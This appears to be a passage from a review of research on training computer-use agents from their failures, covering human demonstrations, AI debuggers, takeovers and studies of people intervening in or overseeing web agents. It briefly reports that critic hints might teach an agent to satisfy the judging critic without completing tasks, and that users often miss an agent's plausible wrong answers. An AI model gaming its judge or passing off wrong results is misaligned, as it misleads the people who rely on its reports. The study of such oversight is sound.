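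He, Jin and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, combined human and machine-made actions in the same trajectory. Two people recorded 312 tasks on Windows computers in one day. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasoning behind each human action. For every step, it also received the person's screen and history and proposed nine other actions, each with its own reasoning. All ten actions became training targets. Nobody carried out the nine alternatives, so the history contained only what the person had done.

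The researchers trained a model with 72 billion parameters and tested it on 141 Windows tasks.

| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 14.9% |
| 312 human trajectories | 17.2% |
| 3,120 trajectories by Claude | 26.2% |
| 312 human and 2,808 by Claude | 26.9% |
| 312 human, with nine alternatives per step | 36.0% |

The human trajectories alone added only about three successful tasks, which could be chance. The model did much better with the alternatives and slightly outperformed Claude itself, which scored 32.6%. The advantage over Claude's own trajectories is about 14 tasks, or 1.8 standard errors if we treat the two results as separate samples.

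That comparison may also overstate the method's benefit. Claude made ten attempts at each of the 312 tasks, and all 3,120 went into training, with no mention of a check for success. Developers would normally discard the failures. On the other hand, many of those failures probably began with one wrong step that spoiled the rest of the attempt. The method avoids this problem because Claude proposed each alternative to a human action from a state on a route that a person had completed.

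In the flight search, the person would reach the unfiltered results and tick "Nonstop". Claude might suggest doing the same, sorting by price first, or opening a menu of further filters, all of which can lead to the right flight. Claude might also suggest ticking "1 stop", and since nobody tries the suggestions, that mistake would become a training target. With a resettable copy of the site, developers could try each suggestion and drop the ones that don't lead to the right flight.

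He and colleagues used states that a person reached and actions mostly from a model, which is almost DAgger in reverse. Their data therefore contain no examples of recovering from the agent's own mistakes. Because nine out of ten target actions came from Claude, it is unclear whether training on the human actions helped at all. The people may have been useful mainly for bringing the computer into the right states.

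The results by application are less encouraging for tasks that machines cannot do. In Chrome, the trained model completed 64.1% of tasks, up from 34.7%. In LibreOffice, an office suite, Claude completed only 2.4% and the trained model 4.8%, or two of 42 tasks. He and colleagues examined 50 tasks that only the trained model had completed and found that it planned better, but they saw no significant improvement in its knowledge of the software or its clicking. An agent that fails because it does not know where a setting is may need something other than this training.

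### Correct but roundabout demonstrations

Carefully recorded demonstrations may still follow a poor route. *SCUBA* (Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) collected demonstrations of tasks in Salesforce, which businesses use to manage customer records. The annotators passed a test and read a help article about each kind of task. They chose from a fixed set of actions on numbered page elements, which kept stray clicks out of the recordings. Reviewers sent rejected recordings to another annotator.

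One demonstration was still longer than necessary. To reach the Reports page, the annotator opened a menu of applications, typed "Reports" and clicked the result, as the help article recommended. An agent that had clicked the "Reports" tab directly copied this longer route after seeing the demonstration.

OpenAI's GPT-5 turned each of these recordings into a short plan, which Dai and colleagues put in the agents' instructions instead of training the agents on the recordings. Claude Sonnet 4, working from screenshots, improved from 27.0% to 47.7%, while GPT-5 improved only from 51.3% to 53.9%. The two sets of tasks may differ, because the scores without demonstrations match whole numbers of successes out of 300 tasks, while most of the scores with demonstrations match whole numbers out of 260. Even if Claude had failed all 40 missing tasks, its original score on the rest would have been only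 31%, so its improvement looks real. The difference in tasks might explain GPT-5's smaller improvement.

For three fifths of the tasks, the agents saw only demonstrations of similar tasks, with different names or settings. Claude did almost as well on these (47%) as on the tasks it had seen demonstrated (48%). So a demonstration of one failed task could help with related ones, even if it takes a longer route than necessary. Training on the demonstrations might not have the same effect.

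### Demonstrating a failed task well

These results suggest that the person should explore the site before recording a demonstration, because agents are likely to fail on confusing sites, where people also take wrong turns. In the flight search, the person could find the "Nonstop" box on the results page, then start again and record only the necessary steps. If developers also want examples of recovering from mistakes, the person should start from the page where the agent went wrong.

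The person should also use actions available to the agent where possible, such as scrolling by full screens and clicking a date instead of dragging a slider. If the task requires dragging, one recording will probably have little effect in a large collection, so it would be better to record several related tasks. Before recording, the person could look at the failed attempt, since the agent may already have found a shorter route through the parts it got right.

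The recording needs a clear ending. He et al. found that their agent's success rate fell from 36.0% to 31.4% when they raised the limit from 30 to 50 steps. The agent often failed to detect that the task was complete, so it continued and undid its work. They attribute this to a lack of long recordings and of training in when to stop. A demonstration of the flight search should end with the person reporting $184, and the reasoning for that step should explain why the task is complete.

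Developers should then check each step individually. A successful attempt can contain wrong actions and a failed one can contain right ones, which is why *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) selects its training data step by step. Machine-made trajectories also need this check. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports misclicks, unnecessary waits and detours in them, and excludes only those steps from the training targets, as Wang and colleagues do with people's mistakes.

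But some automatic checks would remove the corrections that demonstrations of failed tasks are meant to provide. *GUI-Libra* (2026) filters out wrong action types and inaccurate clicks by having a model predict each recorded action ten times and discarding the step if fewer than three predictions match. This probably works well for ordinary data, where a surprising action is often a recording error. In the flight search, though, an agent that almost always ticks "1 stop" would rarely predict "Nonstop". If developers used that agent or a similar model for the check, they would delete the one step that corrects its mistake. A person or a stronger model should review such steps before a filter removes them.

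## Experiments with cheaper substitutes

Developers can use a recording of a person doing a task the agent failed without retraining the agent on it. They can put the demonstration in the agent's prompt (the text and images it receives before it acts) or have a model turn it into written instructions. They can also do without human demonstrations and have AI models find and repair the errors in failed attempts. A prompt helps only if it contains the right demonstration when the task comes up, and AI repair works only on failures that some available model can fix.

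### Showing the agent the same task

*UI-Mate* tests the simplest case, in which the agent sees a demonstration of the same task it is about to attempt. An AI model describes each recorded action. The descriptions omit click coordinates, so the agent has to find each button on the current screen. The model also divides the recording into subtasks, each with a goal and a visible sign of completion. The agent sees a checklist of all the subtasks but the detailed actions for only the current one. Tencent found that an agent shown the full demonstration could lose track of its progress and follow steps from later stages.

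Tencent also trained the agent to use demonstrations. The training data included demonstrations that fully matched the screen, partly matched it, or were irrelevant, so the agent could not succeed by copying them blindly.

One test used 30 OSWorld tasks that the agent had failed but a stronger agent could complete. Over five new runs per task, the agent averaged 40.3% by retrying the tasks without demonstrations and 65.8% with them, a gain of 25.5 points. Four tasks went from a score of zero to perfect scores in every run, but four others got worse, perhaps because the agent misapplied the demonstration or followed it when the screen required a different action.

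On 33 longer office tasks, each spanning three to five applications, demonstrations raised the success rate from 17.2% to 35.4%. The agent also took more steps, 216 on average instead of 173. Without a demonstration, it often stopped after only part of the work.

These results are for demonstrations in general and provide little evidence about human ones. A stronger agent produced most of the recordings, and people then completed unfinished parts and removed detours. The one set that used human recordings contained ten very long tasks, most of them in Godot, a program for making games. The average score rose from 76.8% to 81.2%, with gains on four tasks and small losses on three. The agent also received online tutorials for these tasks, so the recordings may not account for the whole gain.

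A demonstration corrected one of the Godot failures, in which the agent had to set which bullet a game character fires. The agent found the right file but attached it to one copy of the character in the current level, instead of to the template from which the game makes every copy. The two operations look almost identical on screen, so the agent treated the task as finished. When given a demonstration that opened the template first, it changed the template.

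### From one demonstration to related tasks

A demonstration of the same task is useful for work that someone repeats every week, but for most other purposes, a demonstration has to help with tasks that differ from the recorded one. Tencent recorded people doing tasks related to 45 of its office tasks, but so far has reported only a pilot on ten. The demonstrations helped overall after the team repeated sections of them to match the number of items in the new task. For example, a recording of someone updating two customer records would need its update section repeated for a task with five records. Even then, the results were too unstable for Tencent to report as a main finding.

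*Work2Skill* (2026) has better evidence. People recorded 350 tasks in about eight and a half hours of video, and a model turned each recording into written instructions, called a skill. The model read the list of actions and looked at screenshots or stretches of video where a step was unclear. It replaced details such as dates with descriptions of where to find them, and kept the rules, the order of steps and the checks for completion. For the flight search, a skill might include instructions to choose the filter that matches the requested number of stops, and to check which boxes are ticked before sorting by price.

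The agents then attempted the recorded tasks with and without the skills. They also attempted a changed version of each of 64 tasks from MyPCBench, a benchmark of office and everyday tasks that involve a particular user's information. A flight booking, for instance, might have a new destination, date and seat preference. The table gives average scores out of 100, which include partial credit.

| Model | Recorded tasks, no skill | Recorded tasks, with skill | Changed tasks, no skill | Changed tasks, with skill |
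|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.7 | 85.3 | 73.5 | 81.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.5 | 86.2 | 83.3 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.4 | 44.6 | 42.9 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.3 | 34.1 | 27.8 | 36.3 |

The gains were 4.67 to 10.54 points on the recorded tasks and almost as large on the changed ones (3.93 to 8.64 points). So the skills contained more than a record of one task, although each changed task used the same application and much the same procedure. On 286 OSWorld tasks, which the researchers tested only in their original form, the gains were 3.11 to 7.50 points. The smallest gain there was for Claude Opus 4.8, which completed four more tasks, and this could be chance.

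How the model wrote the skill mattered a great deal. Two earlier methods of turning the same recordings into text gave Claude Opus 4.8 no benefit on the recorded MyPCBench tasks. Skills written by the small Qwen model raised GPT-5.5's score by only 1.1 points, while skills written by GPT-5.5 raised the small model's score by 12.4. When GPT-5.5 wrote skills without the still screenshots, its score fell to 74.6, the same as with no skill. A team that sees no improvement from this method should therefore check the skills before blaming the demonstrations.

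*Work2Skill* shows that human recordings help. It does not show that they help more than a model's own experience would, because it did not test skills that a model had written from its own attempts. It also did not use agent failure as a criterion for choosing tasks.

An older study, *AdaptAgent* (Verma, Kaur and colleagues, 2025), tested agents on websites absent from their training. It gave an agent based on GPT-4o one human demonstration of a randomly chosen task from the same site, with screenshots, page elements and the person's choices. The agent's success rate on the unseen sites in Mind2Web rose from 15.8% to 22.5%. Mind2Web counts a task as successful only if every step matches the recorded human route, so the demonstration may partly have taught the agent to take the routes that annotators prefer. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the agent also improved from 17.6%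 to 21.4% on VisualWebArena, which scores many tasks by their results on working websites.

The gains of 3.36 to 7.21 points that Verma and colleagues report include results from an open model that they did retrain. They first trained it to learn from few examples, then fine-tuned it on two demonstrations from each new site. Its smallest gain in that range, 3.36 points on VisualWebArena, was over ordinary training on an equally small set. The gain was 2.0 points over ordinary training on about 3.4 times as many examples.

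More demonstrations in the prompt helped much less than the first one. On a sample of tasks from unseen sites, one demonstration added 7.2 points and nine more added only a further 2.6. But all of these agents completed fewer than a quarter of their tasks on the full benchmarks, and current agents may already have much of the information that GPT-4o got from a first demonstration.

None of these studies compared putting a set of recordings in the prompt with training the same agent on them. Prompting is easier to update when websites change, because developers can correct a written skill by editing a sentence. But it relies on finding the right skill for each task, and in Tencent's own app the user has to choose the demonstration. Training is the more natural remedy if the agent fails because it often clicks slightly to the left of small buttons, since better instructions probably won't help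 much.

### Repairing the attempt that failed

Models can also correct failures without any demonstration. In *CUADebug*, an AI debugger examines a failed attempt step by step, comparing screenshots from before and after each action. It then identifies the step that caused the failure and writes a correction. The system restarts the task just before the error and gives the agent the correction.

The researchers tried this on 144 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. In the table, "memory" means notes from earlier debugging sessions.

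| What the agent received | Who chose the restart point | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| History of the attempt only | people | 20 |
| Its own diagnosis | people | 22 |
| Debugger's diagnosis | debugger | 41 |
| Debugger's diagnosis and memory | people | 43 |
| Human diagnosis | people | 46 |

With the debugger's help, the agent completed roughly twice as many tasks. The fully automatic version did almost as well as the version that used human diagnoses, even though debuggers are not good at finding the exact step. The most accurate debugger picked the same step as the human annotators in 29.2% of Claude's failures and came within two steps of it in 47.9%. The two annotators, working independently, agreed on the step in 85.8% of all the failures they examined. A correction can probably still help when it comes a little early or late.

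The versions compared also used different prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one difference. In a more controlled version of the experiment, the agent completed 18 tasks with the history alone, 37 with the debugger and memory, and 42 with human diagnoses. People kept a small advantage, but they only wrote advice and did not show the agent how to do the tasks. About 100 of the 144 tasks still failed with their advice, and human demonstrations of those tasks might have helped more.

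*MobileForge* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of repair part of a training loop for phone agents. The system explores an app, invents tasks that seem possible there, and has the agent attempt each one several times. After each attempt, a critic model judges whether the agent succeeded, marks the sensible steps and writes a short hint for later attempts. In one example, the agent had to name an audio recording but typed the new name after the old one. The critic's hint was to clear the field first, and the second attempt succeeded.

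On 200 such tasks, the agent succeeded on 77% when it received hints and 52% when it made repeated attempts without them. The repeated attempts control for failures that a plain retry would fix. But the critic both writes the hints and judges the results, so some hints may have taught the agent to satisfy the critic without completing the task. The critic agreed with reference labels on about 90% of attempts when it relied on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and on 77% when it used only open Qwen models.

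Training on these repairs led to much smaller improvements on other tasks. An agent trained on attempts with hints completed 55 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks on the first try. The same model completed 49 after training on attempts without hints, and 47 before any of this training. A second model gained four tasks from the hints, and both models gained three on another benchmark. Each of the four differences could be due to chance, but all are in the same direction.

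The loop helped less with hard tasks. After training on 900 generated tasks, the first model's success rate on AndroidWorld rose from 44.8% to 61.2% on easy tasks but fell from 19.3% to 17.5% on hard ones. The second model, which specialises in operating phones, improved on hard tasks from 19.3% to 29.8%. An agent may need some relevant ability before it can benefit from hints.

### Training on machine-made takeovers

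*Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026) uses a method closer to a human takeover. Like Xiaomi's system, in which a teacher model takes over from a struggling agent, it collects recoveries from situations the agent itself reached. But the model that takes over is a copy of the agent with better instructions.

1. The agent attempts each training task several times, and a program checks the results.
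2. Gemini 3 Pro compares the successes and failures. It writes a skill with a plan, the important things on screen, traps to avoid and signs that the task is complete.
3. The agent starts the task again without the skill. After between 1 and 20 steps, a copy that has the skill takes over.
4. The researchers keep the takeover if the program confirms success and an AI judge finds no loops, accidental successes or unsafe actions.
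5. They train the agent on the takeovers, together with complete demonstrations by stronger models and its own successes. The agent's steps before a takeover appear only in the history.

The trained agent works without the skill. Repeated rounds of this process raised the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter model on OSWorld from 32.7% to 55.1%. That gain also includes the benefit of the complete demonstrations and the agent's own successes. In the first round, training on takeovers made without skills gave a success rate of 39.9%, and adding the skills' written guidance raised it to 45.7%.

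The researchers also had the trained model continue tasks that an earlier version had failed, starting after that version had taken several steps. It completed 39.2% of 142 such tasks, compared with 18.9% for the original model. This is more direct evidence that takeovers can teach recovery than the experiment with coding agents, in which takeovers did not reduce loops.

The method collects takeovers only on tasks that the agent fails alone but completes with the skill. The researchers name difficult tasks as its main weakness, though later rounds can reach some of them as the agent improves. A person could also write the skill or take over on the remaining tasks, but the experiment did not include people.

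### Repairs that do not carry over

An agent that completes a task it previously failed may not have learned anything it can use elsewhere. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, tested this by letting agents learn only from tasks they had already failed three times. The agents wrote lessons from their new failures as notes, skills or more general guidance, without seeing scores, correct answers or examples of success. The models themselves stayed the same.

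On copies of four kinds of website, agents that retried failed tasks with the lessons completed between 3.5% and 15.4% of them. Some of these successes were probably luck, since an agent with a 20% chance of completing a task will fail it three times in a row about half the time. On new tasks from the same sites, most agents did no better than they had at the start. One small model's success rate on a discussion forum fell from 25.9% to 7.4%, or from 7 of 27 tasks to 2. Some agents improved on a simulated shop, including one model whose average score rose from 21.6 to 32.2. Extending the process to 800 failed household tasks in a text-based simulation did not produce lasting gains either.

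Many of the lessons were wrong. In one case, an agent had to look at a statue under a lamp. It searched ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf it tried, left it there and ran out of steps while looking for the lamp. In its lesson, the agent praised searching every container of one type before moving to the next, although this had wasted most of its time.

Even the correct lessons were too closely tied to the tasks that had produced them. When Zhao and colleagues kept only lessons that people had checked, the agents did slightly better on the original tasks in all five combinations they tested, but in four of the five, they still did no better on new tasks than agents without any lessons. An agent that fails the flight search might correctly learn to untick "1 stop" on that airline's site, but that would not help it filter hotels by price.

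On all four websites, agents got the best final results from lessons based on successful attempts, ahead of lessons from failures that came with detailed scores or a chance to investigate further. This seems to favour human demonstrations, which provide a success where the agent has only failures, but it is not conclusive because the successes came from tasks that the agents could already do. The lessons therefore differed in their tasks as well as their outcomes. Zhao and colleagues did not test successes by a person or a stronger model on the failed tasks.

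Their result is strongest against systems that write lessons from failures without information about what would have worked. The training systems above partly avoid this problem. The phone agents use a critic to identify which attempts succeeded, and the takeover method trains only on continuations that passed a program's check. Both also change the model instead of adding notes to its prompt, and both improved on tasks outside their training sets. The criticism applies more to the debugger, because its main test measures only whether the agent can complete the task it has just failed.

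### Failures that still need a person

Suppose a company has two travel accounts, one for client visits and one for training courses, and the booking site accepts either for any trip. An agent that picks the wrong account still gets a confirmation page, and a judge that sees only this page would pass the attempt. If the rule for choosing an account isn't written anywhere a model can find it, retries, hints and stronger models can't reveal it, so someone at the company has to supply it.

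*Work2Skill* makes a similar argument with the request "submit my reimbursement", which leaves out the portal, the receipts and what to check before submitting. Its results fit the argument, since all four models gained more from human recordings on MyPCBench, where tasks involve a user's own circumstances, than on the more general OSWorld tasks. But the benchmarks also differ in their scoring and in the tools available to the agent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.5 on the MyPCBench tasks without any skill, so it could evidently do most of the work without a demonstration. The argument that unwritten knowledge has to come from a person is therefore well reasoned, but experiments support it only weakly. A direct test would be to hide a rule like the one about travel accounts from the agent, then compare the effects of a demonstration, a written sentence and machine repair.

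A written instruction might well work better than a demonstration. Someone who can state the rule about travel accounts needs only a few words, and those words are clearer than a recording of a person silently picking one account. A demonstration is more useful if the procedure is long, or if the person follows rules without thinking to mention them. In either case, the knowledge usually belongs in the company's own prompts, because a shared agent trained on it might apply one company's rule at another.

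It is harder to tell which failures need a person because the task is too difficult for machines. Even with hints, 23% of the generated phone tasks remained unfinished, but some of those may have been impossible, and the critic may have misjudged others. A newer model may also remove the need for help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 203 of 361 OSWorld tasks (56%) before the debugging experiment began, while *UI-Mate* reports a score of 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified. The two tests were not identical, but a model that developers can now buy could probably complete many of the tasks whose failures people diagnosed by hand. It makes sense to try that model before asking a person to demonstrate the task.

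## Studies of people who step in when an agent struggles

If only a person can rescue a failing web agent, the training data depend on what that person does. They may miss the error or notice it six steps late. They may fix one click or finish the whole task, and sometimes they want something other than what they first asked for. Several studies have observed people in this position, but none retrained the web agent on what people did. They therefore show what data people would provide, but not how much an agent would learn from it.

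### Sharing a browser with an agent

Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CowPilot*, built a Chrome extension that lets a person and an agent take turns in the same browser:

1. The agent suggests its next action. The extension highlights the button or field and shows the agent's reason.
2. The user has up to five seconds to object. If they do nothing, the extension carries out the action.
3. If the user pauses the agent or rejects the action, they work on the page themselves while the extension records what they do.
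4. A language model removes stray events from the recording and rewrites the rest as actions the agent could take.
5. When the user clicks "resume", the agent continues, with the user's actions in its history alongside its own.

A user can take over and hand back control as often as they like. If they object within the five seconds before an action runs, the log contains both the wrong action and the right one for the same page. If they react too late, the log contains the mistake and how they repaired it. ByteDance's paid annotators approve or override every action, so they rarely produce examples of repairs. But their approval is better evidence that an action was right than a user's five seconds of silence, since the user may have been looking elsewhere.

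Three of the researchers tested the extension on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of websites. The table gives success rates and average counts per task.

| Who did the task | Success | Agent steps | Human steps | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.48 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o and a person | 95% | 6.36 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Llama 8B alone | 4% | 7.00 | 0 | 0 |
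| Llama 8B and a person | 81% | 4.77 | 4.15 | 1.15 |
| A person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.93 | – |

With GPT-4o, a little over one human step per task doubled the agent's success rate. But the users had built the tool and knew its agent better than any customer would. If all three researchers did every task, people working with the agent succeeded in only about five more attempts than people working alone, a difference that could be chance. The number of human steps also understates the effort, because the person has to watch the agent's steps too. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current agent would probably need help less often and at harder points.

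Using the same "pause" button, people gave GPT-4o short corrections and gave the much weaker Llama something closer to full demonstrations, a difference that is useful for planning data collection. An intervention lasted about 1.6 steps with GPT-4o and 3.6 with Llama. GPT-4o took the final step itself in 52% of tasks, and Llama in only 5%.

### Errors and preferences

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, gave CowPilot to 20 people from outside the team. Each did ten set tasks from Mind2Web and ten of their own choosing, with GPT-4o as the agent. The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, has 400 trajectories with 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps. (The averages reported per task imply only about 500 human steps, so the two figures probably count different things.)

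The participants gave three main reasons for stepping in. They corrected the agent when it chose the wrong element, acted too early or got stuck in a loop. In one case, it picked a location filter before it had finished searching for the product. They also stepped in when the agent's choices did not match what they wanted, and when a page was too difficult for it to use, for example because it had a CAPTCHA or a complicated drop-down menu. Some took over before anything had gone wrong, because the agent had made a mistake on an earlier try and they feared it would make one they could not undo.

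The second reason covers two situations that need different treatment in training. In one, the agent made an error by ignoring a participant's instruction to find shoes under $100. In the other, a participant asked for toothpaste and only thought to specify a brand after seeing what the agent was choosing. The agent had made no mistake, and the intervention added a new requirement.

Before training on a user's correction, developers can check whether a careful stranger could have known the right action from only the instruction and the page. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight and the agent correctly finds one for $184, but it leaves at 6 a.m., so the user takes over and picks one at 9 a.m. for $210. If developers pair that click with the original instruction, they train the agent to ignore the word "cheapest". They could instead add "leaving after 8 a.m." to the instruction, or keep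 the instruction and train the agent to ask the user about departure times.

Users also change their minds partway through a task. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, a web agent that lets people edit its plan and take over the browser. Several added dishes to a restaurant order after seeing the menu. Developers can still use a recording of such a session if they split it where the goal changed and give the second part its own instruction.

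Users' preferences can also hide errors. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes but decided this was "probably good enough". If runs were labeled by the user's verdict, this one would count as a success, and an agent trained on it could learn that finding most of the recipes satisfies a request for all of them.

Data from a much larger number of users suggest that many interruptions have little to do with errors. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used an AI model to sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In 32% of them, users supplied technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In about a fifth, the agent may have done nothing wrong. The user had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or changed the requirements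 (5%). Interruptions also rose from about 5% of the agent's turns to 9% as users gained experience, so more frequent interruptions do not show that an agent is getting worse.

The simplest way to separate these cases is to ask the user. When the user clicks "resume", the extension could offer two choices, "the agent got this wrong" and "I wanted something else". People will sometimes skip the question or pick the wrong answer, but a reviewer who has only the clicks often cannot tell the two cases apart.

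### Four ways of sharing control

Guo and colleagues also measured how often each person stepped in, how many steps they took, how late in the task they acted and whether they returned control. They then used a clustering program to divide the 20 people into four groups. The table shows what a person from each group might do in the flight search.

| Style | Usual behaviour | Possible recording of the flight search |
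|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Steps in rarely and late, then usually keeps control | After step 9, goes back, unticks "1 stop", ticks "Nonstop", opens the top flight and reports $184 |
| Hands-on | Steps in often and fairly late, and sometimes returns control | Corrects the filters after step 6, lets the agent scroll, then opens the right flight |
| Collaborative | Steps in selectively and earlier, and consistently returns control | After step 4, unticks "1 stop", ticks "Nonstop" and clicks "resume" |
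| Hands-off | Hardly ever steps in | None, and the agent reports $129 |

The researchers set the number of groups at four, with an average of five people in each, so a larger study might well divide users differently. However users are grouped, their differences in timing and in handing back control affect what an agent can learn.

In the example, a late takeover gives developers a long ending of five actions, although the agent could probably have done two of them unaided (opening the top flight and reading out its price). Because it runs to the end of the task, it is useful for an agent that doesn't stop when it should. An early handback gives developers only the two actions that fix the problem. If the agent then finishes correctly, they also know that the correction was sufficient.

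If developers pool all the human steps, people who keep control will contribute more steps than people who hand it back, and the training data will contain too many steps from the ends of tasks. Giving every intervention the same total weight, regardless of its length, would prevent this. Hands-off users contribute no corrections, although their agents fail too. To learn from those failures, developers need a program or reviewer to find them afterwards.

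The wording of a button can also change what people do. Participants in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) tried to make slides with OpenAI's web agent, Operator, which showed a "Take Over" button so that they could sign in. They thought it meant they should make the slides themselves. If they had done so, a developer who wanted only the sign-in step would have received a demonstration of the whole task.

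CowCorpus probably also makes the collaboration look smoother than it was. Participants had up to three tries at each task and chose which one to submit. If they tended to submit their best, the dataset leaves out many of the failures that the loop is supposed to learn from.

### Late and missed interventions

People often react to a lack of progress instead of to the mistake that caused it. *Q-OIL* (2026) found this in records of real interventions, though not with web agents. Relative to the best action available, the agent's latest action was nearly as good when people stepped in as when they didn't. The difference was that progress had stalled or reversed over the steps before an intervention. The moment of takeover is therefore a poor guide to where the error happened, and someone still has to look for it earlier in the recording.

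So people are also much more likely to help when an agent keeps clicking a dead button than when it gives a plausible wrong answer. In the flight search, a user might book the $129 flight without realizing that it is the wrong one.

In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six users noticed the estimate, but none of them found the correct answer. The participants were handling three tasks at once, so they had less attention for each than a paid annotator would, but eight of the twelve said they would want to do other things while an agent worked.

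In a second study, twelve people only had to judge finished answers, yet they recognised just 39% to 65% of the wrong ones, depending on how the display summarised the agent's work. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. A third study tested a redesigned display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports similar misplaced confidence among 36 people who checked an agent's programming work.

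Agents are hard to follow live. Many show their written plan beside the moving browser. Eight participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) described switching back and forth between the two, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

An agent that learns only from user interventions will therefore get many examples of escaping loops and few of avoiding plausible mistakes. The failures users miss may do further damage if developers treat every run without a complaint as a success and train on it. Developers could reduce both problems by having a reviewer check a random sample of apparently successful runs.

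Planned checks during a task might let users correct errors sooner. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people use existing agents. When a result was wrong, most of them read the history from the beginning to find the error, corrected it and had the agent redo everything after it. The team then calculated when the agent should pause for confirmation, weighing the time each check takes against the work wasted if an error is found late. In a test with 48 people, these pauses cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 people preferred them. A confirmed checkpoint also helps the training loop, because the search for the error can start there, provided that the user checked properly.

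*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, also with 48 people. Problematic actions were less common when supervision centred on a plan, but people did not become correspondingly better at stopping these actions once they were visible. Interviews suggested that people stepped in when they could tell that their judgement was needed. A company that adopts plan reviews might therefore have fewer failures to learn from, without getting better demonstrations of how to fix those that remain.

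### Can a model predict when people will step in?

Guo and colleagues used CowCorpus to train a model to predict interventions. The model takes the history, the page and the agent's proposed action, and outputs either "ask the user" or "continue". The best version was a fine-tuned Gemma model with 27 billion parameters.

Training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points, but the untrained models were extremely poor. Before training, Gemma chose to ask the user at almost nine out of ten steps. After training, it was correct on 85.3% of steps. A program that never predicts an intervention gets the same score, because people left the agent alone at most steps.

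The test set had 251 steps, and people intervened at 37 of them. The published rates imply that the trained model predicted 8 of these interventions, missed 29 and raised 8 false alarms. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given two examples and allowed to reason, predicted 21 but raised about 74 false alarms. On a score that rewards exact timing, the trained model reached 0.303 and Claude Sonnet 4, without such training, reached 0.293. With so few interventions in the test, this difference is weak evidence that the trained model is better.

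The researchers then added predictors of this kind to the extension, so that it asked for help only when an intervention seemed likely. Sixteen people rated this version 36.8% higher on average than users had rated the original. Asked on a seven-point scale whether they had finished faster than they would have alone, they gave an average answer of 5.25, compared with 4.05 for the original. But twelve of the sixteen had never used the original, so the comparison is mostly between different people. The agent that carried out the tasks was the same in both versions, so the better ratings don't show that it had learned to do anything new.

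A predictor could still help by choosing when to request a demonstration. But if the extension requests help only at moments that resemble past interventions, it will collect more of the corrections people already make and few of the ones they miss. Developers would need to request demonstrations at some random steps too.

### Diagnosing a failure from its recording

Many failures happen when nobody is watching, so someone has to work out what went wrong from a recording. Liu, Sra and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this in *ReUseIt*. Six employees of a large company each examined three failed web tasks, such as searching for flights or finding pets to adopt. They had the instruction, a video of the agent's screen and the written plan it had followed. They explained aloud what had gone wrong, then edited the plan to help the agent next time.

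All six participants found problems, including filters the agent had not applied, pop-ups that blocked it and searches it had filled in but never submitted. Finding the problems took about five minutes per task on average, although the agent's runs on these tasks usually lasted one to three minutes. Talking aloud probably slowed the participants down, but they also often paused and replayed the videos. Writing the guidance took about another five minutes.

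Participants were often unsure why the agent struggled. When a click on a search box did nothing, one participant could not tell whether the agent had missed the box or the website had a glitch. Vague goals such as the "top" result made it hard to say whether the agent had made a mistake, and some of its choices had no visible explanation. Liu and colleagues did not compare the diagnoses with a verified cause, so the study shows that people could identify problems but not how often their diagnoses were correct.

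The guidance helped only slightly. On the same tasks and close variations, the agent succeeded in 68.1% of runs with the original plans and 73.5% with the edited plans. Both averages come from six kinds of task and have wide margins of error, so the true effect could be zero. The plans themselves, which a model had derived from successful runs, helped much more, since the agent succeeded in only 27.9% of runs without one.

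Some people may write better guidance than others. Among three participants who worked on the same three tasks, the agent's success rate with their edits ranged from 69% to 89%. The two participants whose edits led to the highest rates overall had broken the plan into clear steps, listed the actions available on the page and added tips for recovering from problems. The sample is too small to show that these practices caused the difference, but instructions for annotators could easily include them.

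Liu and colleagues then built a system that compares failed and successful runs and adds checks to the plan, such as confirming that a form is complete before submitting it. These automatic plans raised the success rate to 86.5% on the same six kinds of task. When the agent fails a check and can't recover, the system shows the user where the agent got stuck and suggests a remedy. In a second study, seven of nine people found that these messages helped them understand the agent's problems. They wrote 9 pieces of guidance with this system, compared with 17 for each of two simpler versions. An annotator correcting a recorded failure could start from the same kind of message, as long as they also consider errors that the checks missed.

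One participant in the first study objected to writing guidance at all because they could have done the task themselves in the same time. The study did not record anyone doing the task themselves. When a task is short and the cause of the failure is unclear, demonstrating the whole task may well be quicker than explaining the failure, and the recording would not depend on a correct diagnosis.

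## Audits of recorded failures

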